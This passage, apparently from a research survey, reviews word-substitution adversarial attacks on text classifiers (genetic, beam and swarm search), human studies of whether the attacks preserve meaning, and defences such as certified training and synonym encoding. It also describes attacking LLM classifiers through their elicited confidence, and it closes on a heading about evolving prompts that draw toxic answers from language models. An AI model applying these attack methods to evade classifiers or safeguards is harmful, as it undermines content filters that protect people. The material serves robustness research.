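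Random choice therefore did surprisingly well. On MR in this strict space, one method picked positions and substitutes at random, kept any change that improved the score, and stopped when the label flipped. It succeeded on 17.3% of reviews with 15 queries, while greedy search succeeded on 20.6% with 35, although the random method had the advantage of being able to replace a word more than once. When Berger and colleagues removed the constraints, the random method reached 98.7% with 16 queries, and the genetic algorithm reached 99.6% with 2,579.

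They conclude that these tasks are too easy when unconstrained and too restricted otherwise, and that search is not always necessary. But the random method without constraints changed 37.5% of the words, or seven to eight in a twenty-word review, compared with 9.2% for greedy search and 10.3% for the genetic algorithm. Flipping the label may not require much search unless it has to be done with two changes instead of seven. In Yoo and colleagues' HowNet space, which also falls between the two extremes, success on MR ranged from 48.8% with a random order of words to 82.4% with the swarm, so the algorithm clearly mattered.

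The two papers also report different query counts for the genetic algorithm. For MR in the strict space, Yoo and colleagues report 516 queries and Berger and colleagues report 2,659, though their figures for greedy search agree. The ranking is the same with either count, but the exact size of the genetic algorithm's disadvantage is uncertain.

Liu and colleagues, who also developed HydraText, tried to improve on greedy search without using a population. Their local search keeps one text. At each step, it tries every way to add a substitution, restore an original word, or exchange one substitution for another, then makes the one change that raises the score most. It stops when no change raises the score. If the score is submodular and at least one word has more than two substitutes, the method is guaranteed to reach at least half of the best possible score. That does not guarantee a successful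 attack. If the best text scores 90%, the method is only guaranteed to reach 45%, which does not flip a two-label classifier.

Liu and colleagues replaced the search step in five published attacks with local search and tested them on eight datasets and 26 victim models. Local search matched or exceeded the success rates of the population methods, usually with about a tenth of the queries. Restricting it to adding substitutions, which makes it ordinary greedy search, consistently lowered the success rate. Being able to undo an early mistake therefore gives some of the benefit of a population with far fewer queries. Local search would still fail on the two-word example above, because after it chooses C, no single change improves the score and the search stops.

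### Comparisons since 2023

*LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) modified the particle swarm attack by giving particles more varied starting velocities, adapting the inertia weight ω during the run, and adding a greedy mutation. It averaged a 79.1% success rate, compared with 73.0% for Zang and colleagues' version, and took less time than the other population methods tested. LEAP also takes its substitute words from WordNet instead of HowNet, so the changes to the search may not account for the whole gain.

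*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes a beam search that replaces words with predictions from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and can also delete words. Against BERT classifiers for five kinds of misinformation, it succeeded on between 80% and 100% of texts, compared with between 44% and 96% for BERT-Attack, which is greedy. But for rumour detection it needed about twice as many queries as a genetic algorithm, so the query savings beam search showed on short reviews do not hold for every task. Part of its success also comes from loose limits on which edits it can make, since human judges found that only 7% of a sample kept the original meaning.

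The margins between attacks are small when an attacker has few queries and sees only labels. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares three hard-label attacks with a limit of 100 queries. TextHacker, which keeps four candidates, trailed PivotAttack by 0.1 to 5.7 percentage points across five datasets. On MR, TextHacker succeeded on 44.9% of reviews, LimeAttack on 48.3% and PivotAttack on 50.6%. In other tests on MR, against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language model, PivotAttack stayed ahead at every limit from 50 to 500 queries.

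### When a population repays its queries

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of one or two sentences. For longer texts, they recommend importance ranking, or either beam search or particle swarm optimization if compute is not a concern. Later results mostly support this advice, but they also show that local search, which the benchmark did not include, is a strong alternative.

A population is most likely to be worth the extra queries when the text is long, each word has several substitutes, and the attacker can query the model almost without limit. These conditions fit a developer testing their own classifier better than an outsider who pays for each query or might attract attention. On Yelp with WordNet substitutes, the swarm found about 11% more adversarial examples than beam search but used three times as many queries for each one. With HowNet substitutes, it found only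 1% more, again using about three times as many queries.

The case for crossover in particular is weak, because neither Zang and colleagues nor Yoo and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm without crossover for the same number of queries. An attacker who wants several candidates can start with beam search, and has reason to try a population only if widening the beam stops helping.

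## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

The success rates in the comparisons of search methods count flipped labels, but a flipped label is a classifier error only if the original label is still correct. In one film review, the 2018 genetic attack changed "one of the worst films" to "one of the biggest films", and the victim model's prediction changed from negative to positive. The new phrase is no longer an insult, but the review still contains "the only glittering spots", which hints at a bad film, so fair readers could disagree about whether the attack succeeded.

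The problem grows as classifiers improve. If a classifier follows meaning closely, an alteration that changes its label is more likely to have changed the text's meaning too.

### Label, meaning, grammar and naturalness

Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label that people give it. These are separate properties. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a task to tell Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In sentiment tasks, it is common for the meaning to change while the label stays the same. For example, a review can be just as favourable after "pie" is replaced with "ham".

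An altered text can also become ungrammatical or unnatural even when it keeps its meaning. TextFooler changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical but still negative. It changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical, but a reader might well suspect that a program had altered it.

So far, validity has concerned only the label. Whether the other properties matter depends on what the attack is meant to prove or achieve.

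### What the automatic checks miss

A genetic attack produces thousands of candidates for each text, so programs have to check during the search whether each one keeps the original meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested the usual checks on news articles.

Checking the similarity of counter-fitted word vectors filters out antonyms well but synonyms of the wrong sense poorly. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is an acceptable replacement for "recommend" and "urge" is not, although "urge" is a synonym in other sentences. Chiang and Lee scored the check on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.98 at separating same-sense synonyms from antonyms, but only 0.63 at separating same-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones.

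Ren and colleagues' greedy attack, which takes its replacement words from WordNet, often picks synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms for the sense used in the text, and 75.4% were synonyms for another sense. WordNet's lists are a strict standard, since a word outside them may still fit, but a synonym for the wrong sense usually does not.

Sentence encoders are also poor at detecting changes in meaning. BAE and TextFooler use them to compare each replaced word, along with up to seven words on either side, with the same passage in the original. Replacing a word with an antonym scored about as high as replacing it with a synonym. Even replacing it with a random common word left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often set their minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower.

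Perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average loss per word, measures how predictable a text is to the model. It doesn't compare the text with the original, so a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning can score just as well. Grammar checkers don't make this comparison either, and they also miss errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool, a widely used checker, found no mistakes, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

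An attack makes these gaps worse because it searches until it finds text that both passes the filter and changes the classifier's label. A filter that works on ordinary writing can therefore fail on most of the texts the search returns.

Researchers have begun to use large language models as judges instead, as Guo and colleagues did for LBA. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compares such judges with people on 529 pairs of original and edited reviews. It reports that the better judge agreed with the human majority 92% of the time, about as often as a single human rater. But the acceptance rule, which used the judges' answers, rejected half of the edits that people considered correct, partly for poor fluency or for changes that the human labels did not cover. The edits did not come from a search for text that would fool the judge, which would be a harder test.

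People do not fully agree on whether an altered text keeps its meaning. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators compared 150 altered texts with the originals. Their agreement was 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's judgments matched theirs about equally well, at 0.68 and 0.64.

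### How often readers keep the original label

In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang and colleagues used human readers to check whether the altered texts kept their meaning. They sampled 200 successful adversarial examples per attack from SST-2, whose sentences average 17 words. Three workers labelled each text as positive or negative, and the majority vote decided the label.

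| Attack | Valid, LSTM as victim | Valid, BERT as victim |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 genetic attack | 65.5% | 74.5% |
| WordNet synonyms, greedy search | 72.0% | 66.5% |
| Sememes, particle swarm | 70.5% | 72.0% |
| 2018 genetic attack, loosened | 59.5% | 56.5% |

The workers' majority matched the original label for 90.0% of unaltered sentences, so some of the apparent failures on altered text are ordinary disagreement. Agreement was 15.5 to 24.5 percentage points lower for the three standard attacks. Each did significantly worse than unaltered text, but the differences among them were not significant. The automatic scores separated the attacks more clearly. Against BERT, the swarm's texts had the lowest perplexity and the fewest added grammar errors, yet the workers accepted slightly more of the genetic attack's texts.

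Multiplying the success rate by the share of valid examples gives a rough rate of valid successes. Loosening the genetic attack's limits raised its success rate against BERT by about 17 points, but the rate of valid successes fell from 49% to 47%, so the whole improvement consisted of texts that readers no longer labelled as before. Against the LSTM, the success rate rose from 67.7% to 90.3% and the rate of valid successes from 44% to 54%.

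A larger study had more favorable results for genetic attacks. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 adults about more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of at most 50 words. The altered reviews came from nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each participant first judged five altered and five unrelated original texts without knowing which were which. They then looked for a stated number of replaced words in four more altered texts, and finally compared those four with their originals.

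Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of altered texts and 88.8% of originals. The differences between attacks were large:

| Attack | Correctly labelled | Suspected as computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Genetic Algorithm | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster variant of the 2018 attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
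| Sememes, particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

The labels for both genetic attacks were statistically indistinguishable from those for unaltered text. The Improved Genetic Algorithm can replace the same word repeatedly, which could let the meaning drift, but this had no detectable effect on the labels. BAE did little better than chance, although its replacements come from a language model and suit the surrounding sentence.

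Participants often found the altered texts unnatural, suspecting 60.3% of them compared with 21.4% of the originals. Texts with more changed words looked more suspicious, which gave the genetic attacks an advantage because both stop at a modification rate of 20%, while Dyrmishi and colleagues spread their sample evenly over rates up to 40%. The number of changes had no measurable effect on validity, so the lower cap probably does not explain why the genetic attacks did well on that measure.

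The survey also casts doubt on grammar as a measure of naturalness. Participants reported new grammar errors in 40.6% of altered texts, whereas LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. Participants suspected texts less often when they noticed errors (44.6%) than when they noticed none (73.0%), perhaps because people expect online reviews to contain mistakes.

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that 86% of the faster genetic attack's successful examples on IMDB reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler and 82% for both BAE and the swarm attack. These results are close to the 92.3% in the small 2018 user study. The greater length of IMDB reviews probably helps preserve their sentiment.

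Mozes and colleagues also had 43 crowdworkers attack the same classifier by hand. The workers could replace single words, saw the classifier's response after each attempt, and were told to preserve meaning and grammar. They flipped the label in 49% of reviews, but only 58% of those successes kept the original sentiment. Even people trying to keep the meaning find it hard to do so while changing the classifier's label.

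Almost all this evidence comes from sentiment classification, where small changes in meaning often leave the correct label unchanged. *AdvExpander* (2020) includes a test on QQP, where the classifier decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Human accuracy there fell to 71.5% on TextFooler's examples, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". These studies include no comparable human ratings for the genetic attack on entailment.

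### Setting the limits by human judgement

Morris and colleagues tested whether the altered texts kept their meaning, which is a stricter test than whether they kept their label. Ten people compared each original text with its altered version, shown side by side with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree").

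When a survey asks only how "similar" two texts are, people tend to give high ratings to pairs that share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. Morris and colleagues suspect that such questions inflated earlier attacks' ratings for preserving meaning.

They then used human ratings to choose new limits for the search, in two steps:

1. Workers rated pairs of words on whether swapping one for the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. From these ratings, Morris and colleagues set the minimum cosine similarity between word vectors at 0.9.
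2. With that limit in place, they generated examples at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 examples from each. At 0.98, the average reached agreement.

TextFooler originally required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between a word and its replacement. Morris and colleagues give the 2018 attack's minimum as 0.75, which assumes that its distance limit of 0.5 is a squared distance. If the limit is a plain distance, the minimum would be 0.875.

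They built the new limits into TextFooler, added LanguageTool to reject new grammar errors, and attacked BERT again.

| Data | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI entailment | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
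| MultiNLI entailment | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

Removing the word-vector limit raised the success rate on MR the most, from 10.6% to 52.9%. Without the sentence limit it rose to 28.7%, and without the grammar check to 11.6%. The new examples were also harder for people to spot. Their accuracy at telling real MR reviews from altered ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

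Using a genetic algorithm instead of greedy search only slightly improved the attack's success rate under the new limits. When Morris and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm on MR, it succeeded on 95.0% of reviews under TextFooler's original limits and 12.0% under the new ones, compared with 10.6% for greedy search. It also took an average of 4,432 queries, while greedy search took 27.

These limits reject some good substitutions, so 12% is not the share of reviews for which a valid adversarial example exists. They also accept some bad ones. Chiang and Lee found that the stricter attack often just changes a verb's form, because different forms of a word have very similar vectors and LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors. One published attack succeeded by changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". BERT did fail here, since the advice is just as negative, but the example is better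 evidence of sensitivity to word endings than to synonyms.

### Judging every replacement

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) give the harshest estimate in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They examined TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and Ren and colleagues' WordNet attack on news articles and Yelp reviews. None of these attacks uses a genetic algorithm. For each attack, workers saw 100 replacements, each in a fragment of about eleven words, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. Ten workers rated each replacement.

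Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 13% for the WordNet attack, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. BAE had the lowest share despite having the strictest sentence-similarity limit of the four, which again shows that passing this check is little guarantee that a text keeps its meaning.

Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement in the text is valid. If a share q of replacements pass, and p(i) is the probability that an attack replaces i words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

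Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ.

With q = 0.24, a text with one replacement passes 24% of the time, a text with two about 6%, and a text with three about 1.4%. Averaged over the actual numbers of replacements, the pass rate is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. The paper therefore concludes that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

The formula assumes that replacements in the same text are good or bad independently of each other. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true, but argue that the estimate is probably too high, partly because people become less tolerant as changes accumulate. It could also be too low, because if good replacements cluster in certain texts, more attacks are valid than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where all of TextFooler's good replacements fell in the same texts and each text had the same number of changes, 24% of its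 attacks would be valid.

The larger gap is between this definition and the label-based one. By Hauser and colleagues' count, about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid, yet Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants labeled 85.9% of its texts correctly. Both figures can be roughly right, because a clumsy replacement for a word about the plot fails Hauser and colleagues' test without changing the reviewer's opinion. The 85.9% figure supports the claim that the classifier got the sentiment wrong, but not the claim that BERT fails when someone merely exchanges a few words for true synonyms.

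Hauser and colleagues also found a flaw in TextFooler's sentence check, which compares the text after each replacement with the previous version instead of the original. Small permitted changes can therefore add up to a large one. Comparing with the original at the same threshold cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on news and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With moderately tighter limits, 0.80 for words and 0.90 for sentences, the success rate fell to 7.5% on news and 11.1% on Yelp.

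### When an attacker need not be subtle

One reply is that real attackers do not care about elegant prose. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that researchers use adversarial text for several purposes, including security, evaluation, explaining models and producing training data, and often mix them up. They argue that security research should start from what attackers want.

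This argument is convincing where readers tolerate visible changes. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared document. People who download it know that someone has altered it to get past a filter, and don't mind as long as the content is intact. Similarly, the target of an abusive message can understand an insult with an odd word in it. A developer who wants extra training data can also accept some awkward texts. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* allows obvious errors when the goal is to make a model more robust, but not in practical attacks.

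The reply fails for phishing and fake news, which have to persuade people who may be suspicious, and in every case the altered text must still be valid. If an abusive message no longer reads as abuse, the filter is right to let it through. A researcher who wants to show that a classifier misunderstands language also needs the text to keep its original meaning.

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the changes also has little reason to use a genetic algorithm, which may take thousands of queries to find inconspicuous ones. Chen and colleagues' own attack uses simple heuristic rules, which they report have higher practical value than earlier methods.

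## Defences tested against genetic attacks

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and a genetic attack fools it on 10 of those 90. Its accuracy under attack is 80%, but a longer run or a better algorithm might have fooled it on 20 more. A defender would rather know the robust accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly in every allowed wording.

Nobody can compute robust accuracy by trying every wording of a long text. With the substitute lists that Jia and colleagues used, one IMDB review has 10²⁷¹ versions. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because every text it flips is not robust. A proof can give a lower bound, the certified accuracy, which is the share of texts for which it shows that no allowed substitution can change a correct prediction. Both bounds apply only to the substitutions on the lists.

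### Adding adversarial examples to the training data

The adversarial training of 2018 did not make the LSTM more robust. Zang and colleagues tried adversarial training again, with a larger share of adversarial examples, in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*. They attacked a bidirectional LSTM on its own training sentences from SST-2 until they had 692 adversarial examples, a tenth of the original training set. They then added these examples to the training set, retrained the model and attacked it again. They did this separately for three attacks, and once more with 692 examples from the swarm attack that they had checked by hand for validity.

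| Attack | Success before retraining | After genetic examples | After greedy examples | After swarm examples | After valid swarm examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 genetic attack | 67.7% | −2.6 | −0.6 | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| WordNet synonyms, greedy | 73.3% | −2.7 | −3.5 | −3.1 | −3.5 |
| Sememes, swarm | 93.8% | −1.1 | 0.0 | −2.9 | −4.3 |

Training on unchecked examples never lowered an attack's success rate by more than about 3.5 percentage points, and training on valid examples lowered it by at most 5.1. The swarm attack still succeeded about 89% of the time against a model trained on valid swarm examples.

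Invalid examples probably did some harm, because retraining on an altered sentence that no longer fits its original label teaches the classifier a mistake. Human readers had accepted 70.5% of the swarm's examples against this type of model, so up to about 200 of the 692 unchecked examples may have had the wrong label.

The larger problem with retraining on adversarial examples is that each example covers only one allowed version of a sentence, and even a twenty-word sentence can have 20.4 million. The retrained model may learn that version while the search finds another.

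Jia and colleagues tried to improve coverage by adding four random variants of every training text, which requires no search. On IMDB, this raised a convolutional network's accuracy under a genetic attack from 7.9% to 35.2%. Even with up to 64 variants per text, accuracy under attack never got very high. On SNLI, four variants raised a simple model's accuracy under attack from 40.5% to 68.5%. This fits the coverage explanation, because SNLI's hypotheses are short and so have far fewer variants.

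### How interval bounds work

Jia and colleagues' main defence uses interval bound propagation to account for all the substitutes at once. This method, which comes from image classification, tracks the smallest and largest values each part of a network could produce.

In an invented example, a network represents each word with two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and "terrible" has two allowed substitutes. The first neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.2.

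| Word | x₁ | x₂ | Neuron's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| horrific | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| horrifying | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The method starts by drawing the smallest box around the three words, with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.6 and 0.9. It then computes the neuron's value at the centre of the box and the furthest it can move from there:

centre = 2 × 0.3 − 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.05

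radius = 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.15 = 0.35

The neuron's value must therefore lie between −0.3 and 0.4. A ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so the interval becomes 0 to 0.4. The next layer takes that interval as its input, and the process repeats up to the final score.

Suppose the final score is the ReLU's output minus 0.5, and a score below 0 means a negative review. The score must then lie between −0.5 and −0.1, which proves that the network labels the review negative whichever of the three words it contains.

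If the last layer multiplied the ReLU's output by 1.5 before subtracting 0.5, the interval would run from −0.5 to 0.1 and would not prove robustness. Yet the three words would all have negative scores of −0.5, −0.05 and −0.2. The bound fails because the box includes the corner at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, where there is no word. A text without a certificate may therefore still be robust.

In a full review, every word gets its own box, and one pass through the network covers all combinations. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running the genetic attack on them took more than three hours.

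The intervals are usually too wide to prove anything about an ordinary network, so Jia and colleagues trained networks to keep them narrow. Training minimises

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper bound on the worst-case loss,

where κ sets how much robustness counts. On IMDB it rose to 0.8 during training, while the boxes grew gradually from single points to full size. The network also learned to transform the word vectors before the method drew the boxes, so that substitutes fitted into them more tightly. Without this step, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% on the development set.

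### Certified models under the genetic attack

To test the models, Jia and colleagues changed the 2018 attack. They fixed each position's substitutes in advance to prevent meaning drift, and let the search change any number of words. They kept the population of 60 but ran 40 generations instead of 20. They also used a faster language model to check each substitute with six words of context on either side, instead of the original one word. They applied this filter only in testing, so the models trained against more substitutes than the attack could use.

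| Data and model | Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| | random variants | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| | certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| | random variants | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| | certified | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| | random variants | 68.5% | 7.7% |
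| | certified | 75.0% | 72.7% |

For the certified convolutional network, the two bounds on robust accuracy are only 0.8 points apart. With the listed substitutes, no search could bring its accuracy on these 1,000 reviews below 74.2%, so the genetic algorithm missed adversarial examples for at most eight reviews. For the network trained on random variants, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

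Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network and from 83% to 79% for the simple model on SNLI. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long. The certified network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it larger did not help.

Some of this loss may come from the substitutes. In two published examples, the attack changed "wait till" to "wait unless" and "creepy guy" to "terrifying buddy". A classifier that must give the same answer for all such pairs has to ignore some differences in meaning.

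The certified network's remaining errors were mostly on reviews it had originally labelled with low confidence. Only 14% were on reviews it had labelled with more than 70% confidence, compared with 92% of the ordinary network's errors.

### Certificates for larger models

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies interval bound propagation to character changes as well as synonyms. The method suits shallow networks because the intervals tend to widen at every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives no certified accuracy for interval bounds on BERT, where they become too loose to use. Its own method achieves 76.45% certified accuracy on IMDB.

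Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the classifier as a black box. One version shows the classifier many copies of a text, each with a different random selection of words left visible, and takes a vote. If an attacker changes d of a text's n words and each copy shows s words, the probability that a copy shows none of the changed words is

C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With twenty words, two of them visible and four changed, this is 120/190, or about 63%. Those copies look the same as before, so the attacker can influence only the other 37%. In a two-label task, a label that wins 90% of the votes keeps at least 53% and still wins. With five changed words, the attacker can influence about 45% of the copies, and the guarantee is lost.

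This guarantee holds for any replacement words, not just listed synonyms, but the classifier has to classify from very little text. In practice, the defender also has to estimate the vote from a limited number of copies. *CluCERT* (2025) builds on this calculation to certify large language models.

### One code for every group of synonyms

Wang and colleagues tried a simpler defence, the Synonym Encoding Method, which replaces similar words with a shared code before the text reaches the classifier. If "terrible" and "horrific" have the same code, swapping one for the other cannot change the classifier's output.

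The method goes through the dictionary word by word. If a word has no code yet, the method assigns it the code of its nearest synonym that has one, or a new code if none does. It then assigns the same code to all of that word's synonyms that still lack one. Wang and colleagues put this encoder in front of the classifier and retrained the classifier on the original data.

The result depends on the order in which the method processes the words. In the earlier chain from "terrible" through "fearsome" and "formidable" to "impressive", assume that only adjacent words count as synonyms. If the method processes "terrible" first and "impressive" second, "fearsome" shares a code with "terrible", and "formidable" shares one with "impressive". An attacker can then still change the input by replacing "fearsome" with "formidable". If the method processes "formidable" second instead, "formidable" takes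 the code that "fearsome" got from "terrible" and passes it to "impressive", so the classifier can no longer distinguish terrible acting from impressive acting.

The encoder never merges two existing codes, so its protection is incomplete. Merging every chain of synonyms completely would be much worse, though, because even "good" and "bad" would then share a code.

Wang and colleagues tested the encoder with their Improved Genetic Algorithm, which can replace the same word more than once. It first creates one candidate for each word in the text by replacing that word with the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label. Crossover joins the beginning of one parent to the end of another at a random point. Mutation then replaces a random word in the child with the synonym that most lowers that probability.

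Against an encoded model, a first replacement often has no effect because the new word has the same code as the original. A second replacement can reach a synonym of the synonym, which may have a different code.

These results are for convolutional networks, each attacked on 200 texts. The adversarial training used examples from Ren and colleagues' greedy WordNet attack, equal in number to 10% of the training set.

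| Data | Test | No defence | Adversarial training | Synonym encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | no attack | 88.7% | 89.1% | 86.8% |
| | 2018 genetic attack | 7.1% | 10.7% | 71.8% |
| | Improved Genetic Algorithm | 0.9% | 2.7% | 65.1% |
| Yahoo questions | no attack | 68.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| | 2018 genetic attack | 13.7% | 16.6% | 59.2% |
| | Improved Genetic Algorithm | 8.9% | 10.0% | 51.4% |

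Encoding lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points, much less than certified training did. But the better search lowered accuracy by a further 7 to 8 points, and by 13 for an LSTM on Yahoo. Without a certificate, there is no way to know how much more an even better search would lower it.

### Benchmarks with equal rules

Wang and colleagues built their encoder from the same kind of synonym lists that the attacks used, but a real attacker can choose other words. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared ten existing defences and a new one on BERT without giving the defenders the attackers' synonym lists. The attacks could change at most 10% of the words in IMDB reviews and 30% in news articles, choose from 50 substitutes per word, and make 50 queries for each word in the text.

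The comparison omits genetic attacks, which were slow and performed poorly in preliminary tests with this query limit. With 50 substitutes to test per mutation, creating a first generation of 60 candidates could take 3,000 queries, while the limit for an average news article of 44 words is 2,200.

These are some of the results on IMDB:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
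|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial examples added | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| RanMASK | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| SAFER | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++, the defence that Li and colleagues introduced, is adversarial training on word embeddings. At each training step, it uses gradients to find changes to the embeddings that increase the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the changed embeddings. These usually match no real words, so they can't be used to attack text, but they still work for training. On IMDB, FreeLB++ was the best defence against both attacks, though the classifier still lost more than half of its accuracy. Some of that loss probably doesn't reflect real errors, since TextFooler often changes a text's meaning.

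Defences work much better when they use the attacker's synonym list. ASCC trains the classifier on worst-case mixtures of a word's embedding and those of its synonyms. On news articles, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.2% to 39.0% when it used the attacker's list. The accuracy of SAFER, which averages the classifier's scores over copies of the text with words replaced by random synonyms, rose from 31.8% to 46.6%.

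Hiding the scores can also make a defence look stronger than it is. When SAFER returned the share of votes for each label instead of average scores, its accuracy under TextFooler on news rose to 78.6%. Most votes went to the same label, so small changes to the text no longer moved the score that guided the attack. An attack designed for hard-label access might do better, and Li and colleagues recommend against using voting to demonstrate a new defence.

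A later comparison does include the 2018 genetic attack. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, tested defences on smaller networks, with up to eight substitutes per word. These are the results on IMDB:

| Defence | Convolutional network, clean | Under genetic attack | Bidirectional LSTM, clean | Under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
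| None | 89.7% | 2.6% | 89.1% | 1.6% |
| Synonym encoding | 87.6% | 63.5% | 86.8% | 63.7% |
| ATFL | 85.0% | 66.8% | 85.1% | 75.5% |
| ASCC | 84.8% | 75.5% | 84.3% | 76.8% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 76.0% | 77.6% | 67.8% |
| Growth bound matrices | 90.2% | 76.6% | 89.6% | 77.8% |

ATFL is a form of adversarial training that uses a fast gradient-based attack to generate examples during training. It gets far better results than training on a fixed set of adversarial examples, which suggests that the weakness came from the fixed set rather than from adversarial training itself.

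Bouri and Saoud's own method, growth bound matrices, computes a limit on how strongly each input can affect each output, and training keeps these limits small. It did best on this test without losing clean accuracy. However, they describe 84.3% as its certified accuracy on IMDB. That cannot be right for these substitutions, because the genetic attack reduced the same models' accuracy to below 78%. The 84.3% matches the models' accuracy under the swarm attack, so it appears to be another upper bound.

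### Classifiers built on large language models

Many developers now classify text by asking a large language model for a label. An attacker usually sees only the label, but can also ask the model how confident it is. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) used the stated confidence to attack LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on sentiment, news topics and yes-or-no questions.

Formento and colleagues prompted the model for several guesses, then for its confidence in each on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest", and combined the answers into a score for each label. Their attack tried counter-fitted synonyms for up to five randomly chosen words and kept the replacements that lowered the correct label's score. It succeeded more often than earlier hard-label attacks and needed fewer queries. The attack used greedy search, but a genetic algorithm could use the same score as its fitness.

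Both models are small and old by late 2026 standards. Larger models can also be vulnerable. In hard-label tests, Guo and colleagues flipped GPT-4o's label on most short film reviews, though that result includes no human check of whether the reviews kept their meaning.

By contrast, *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that synonym swaps and similar edits hardly affect Jev, a model trained by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions. The benchmark therefore focuses on attackers who can write the description of the situation Jev must judge.

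## Evolving prompts that draw toxic answers from language models

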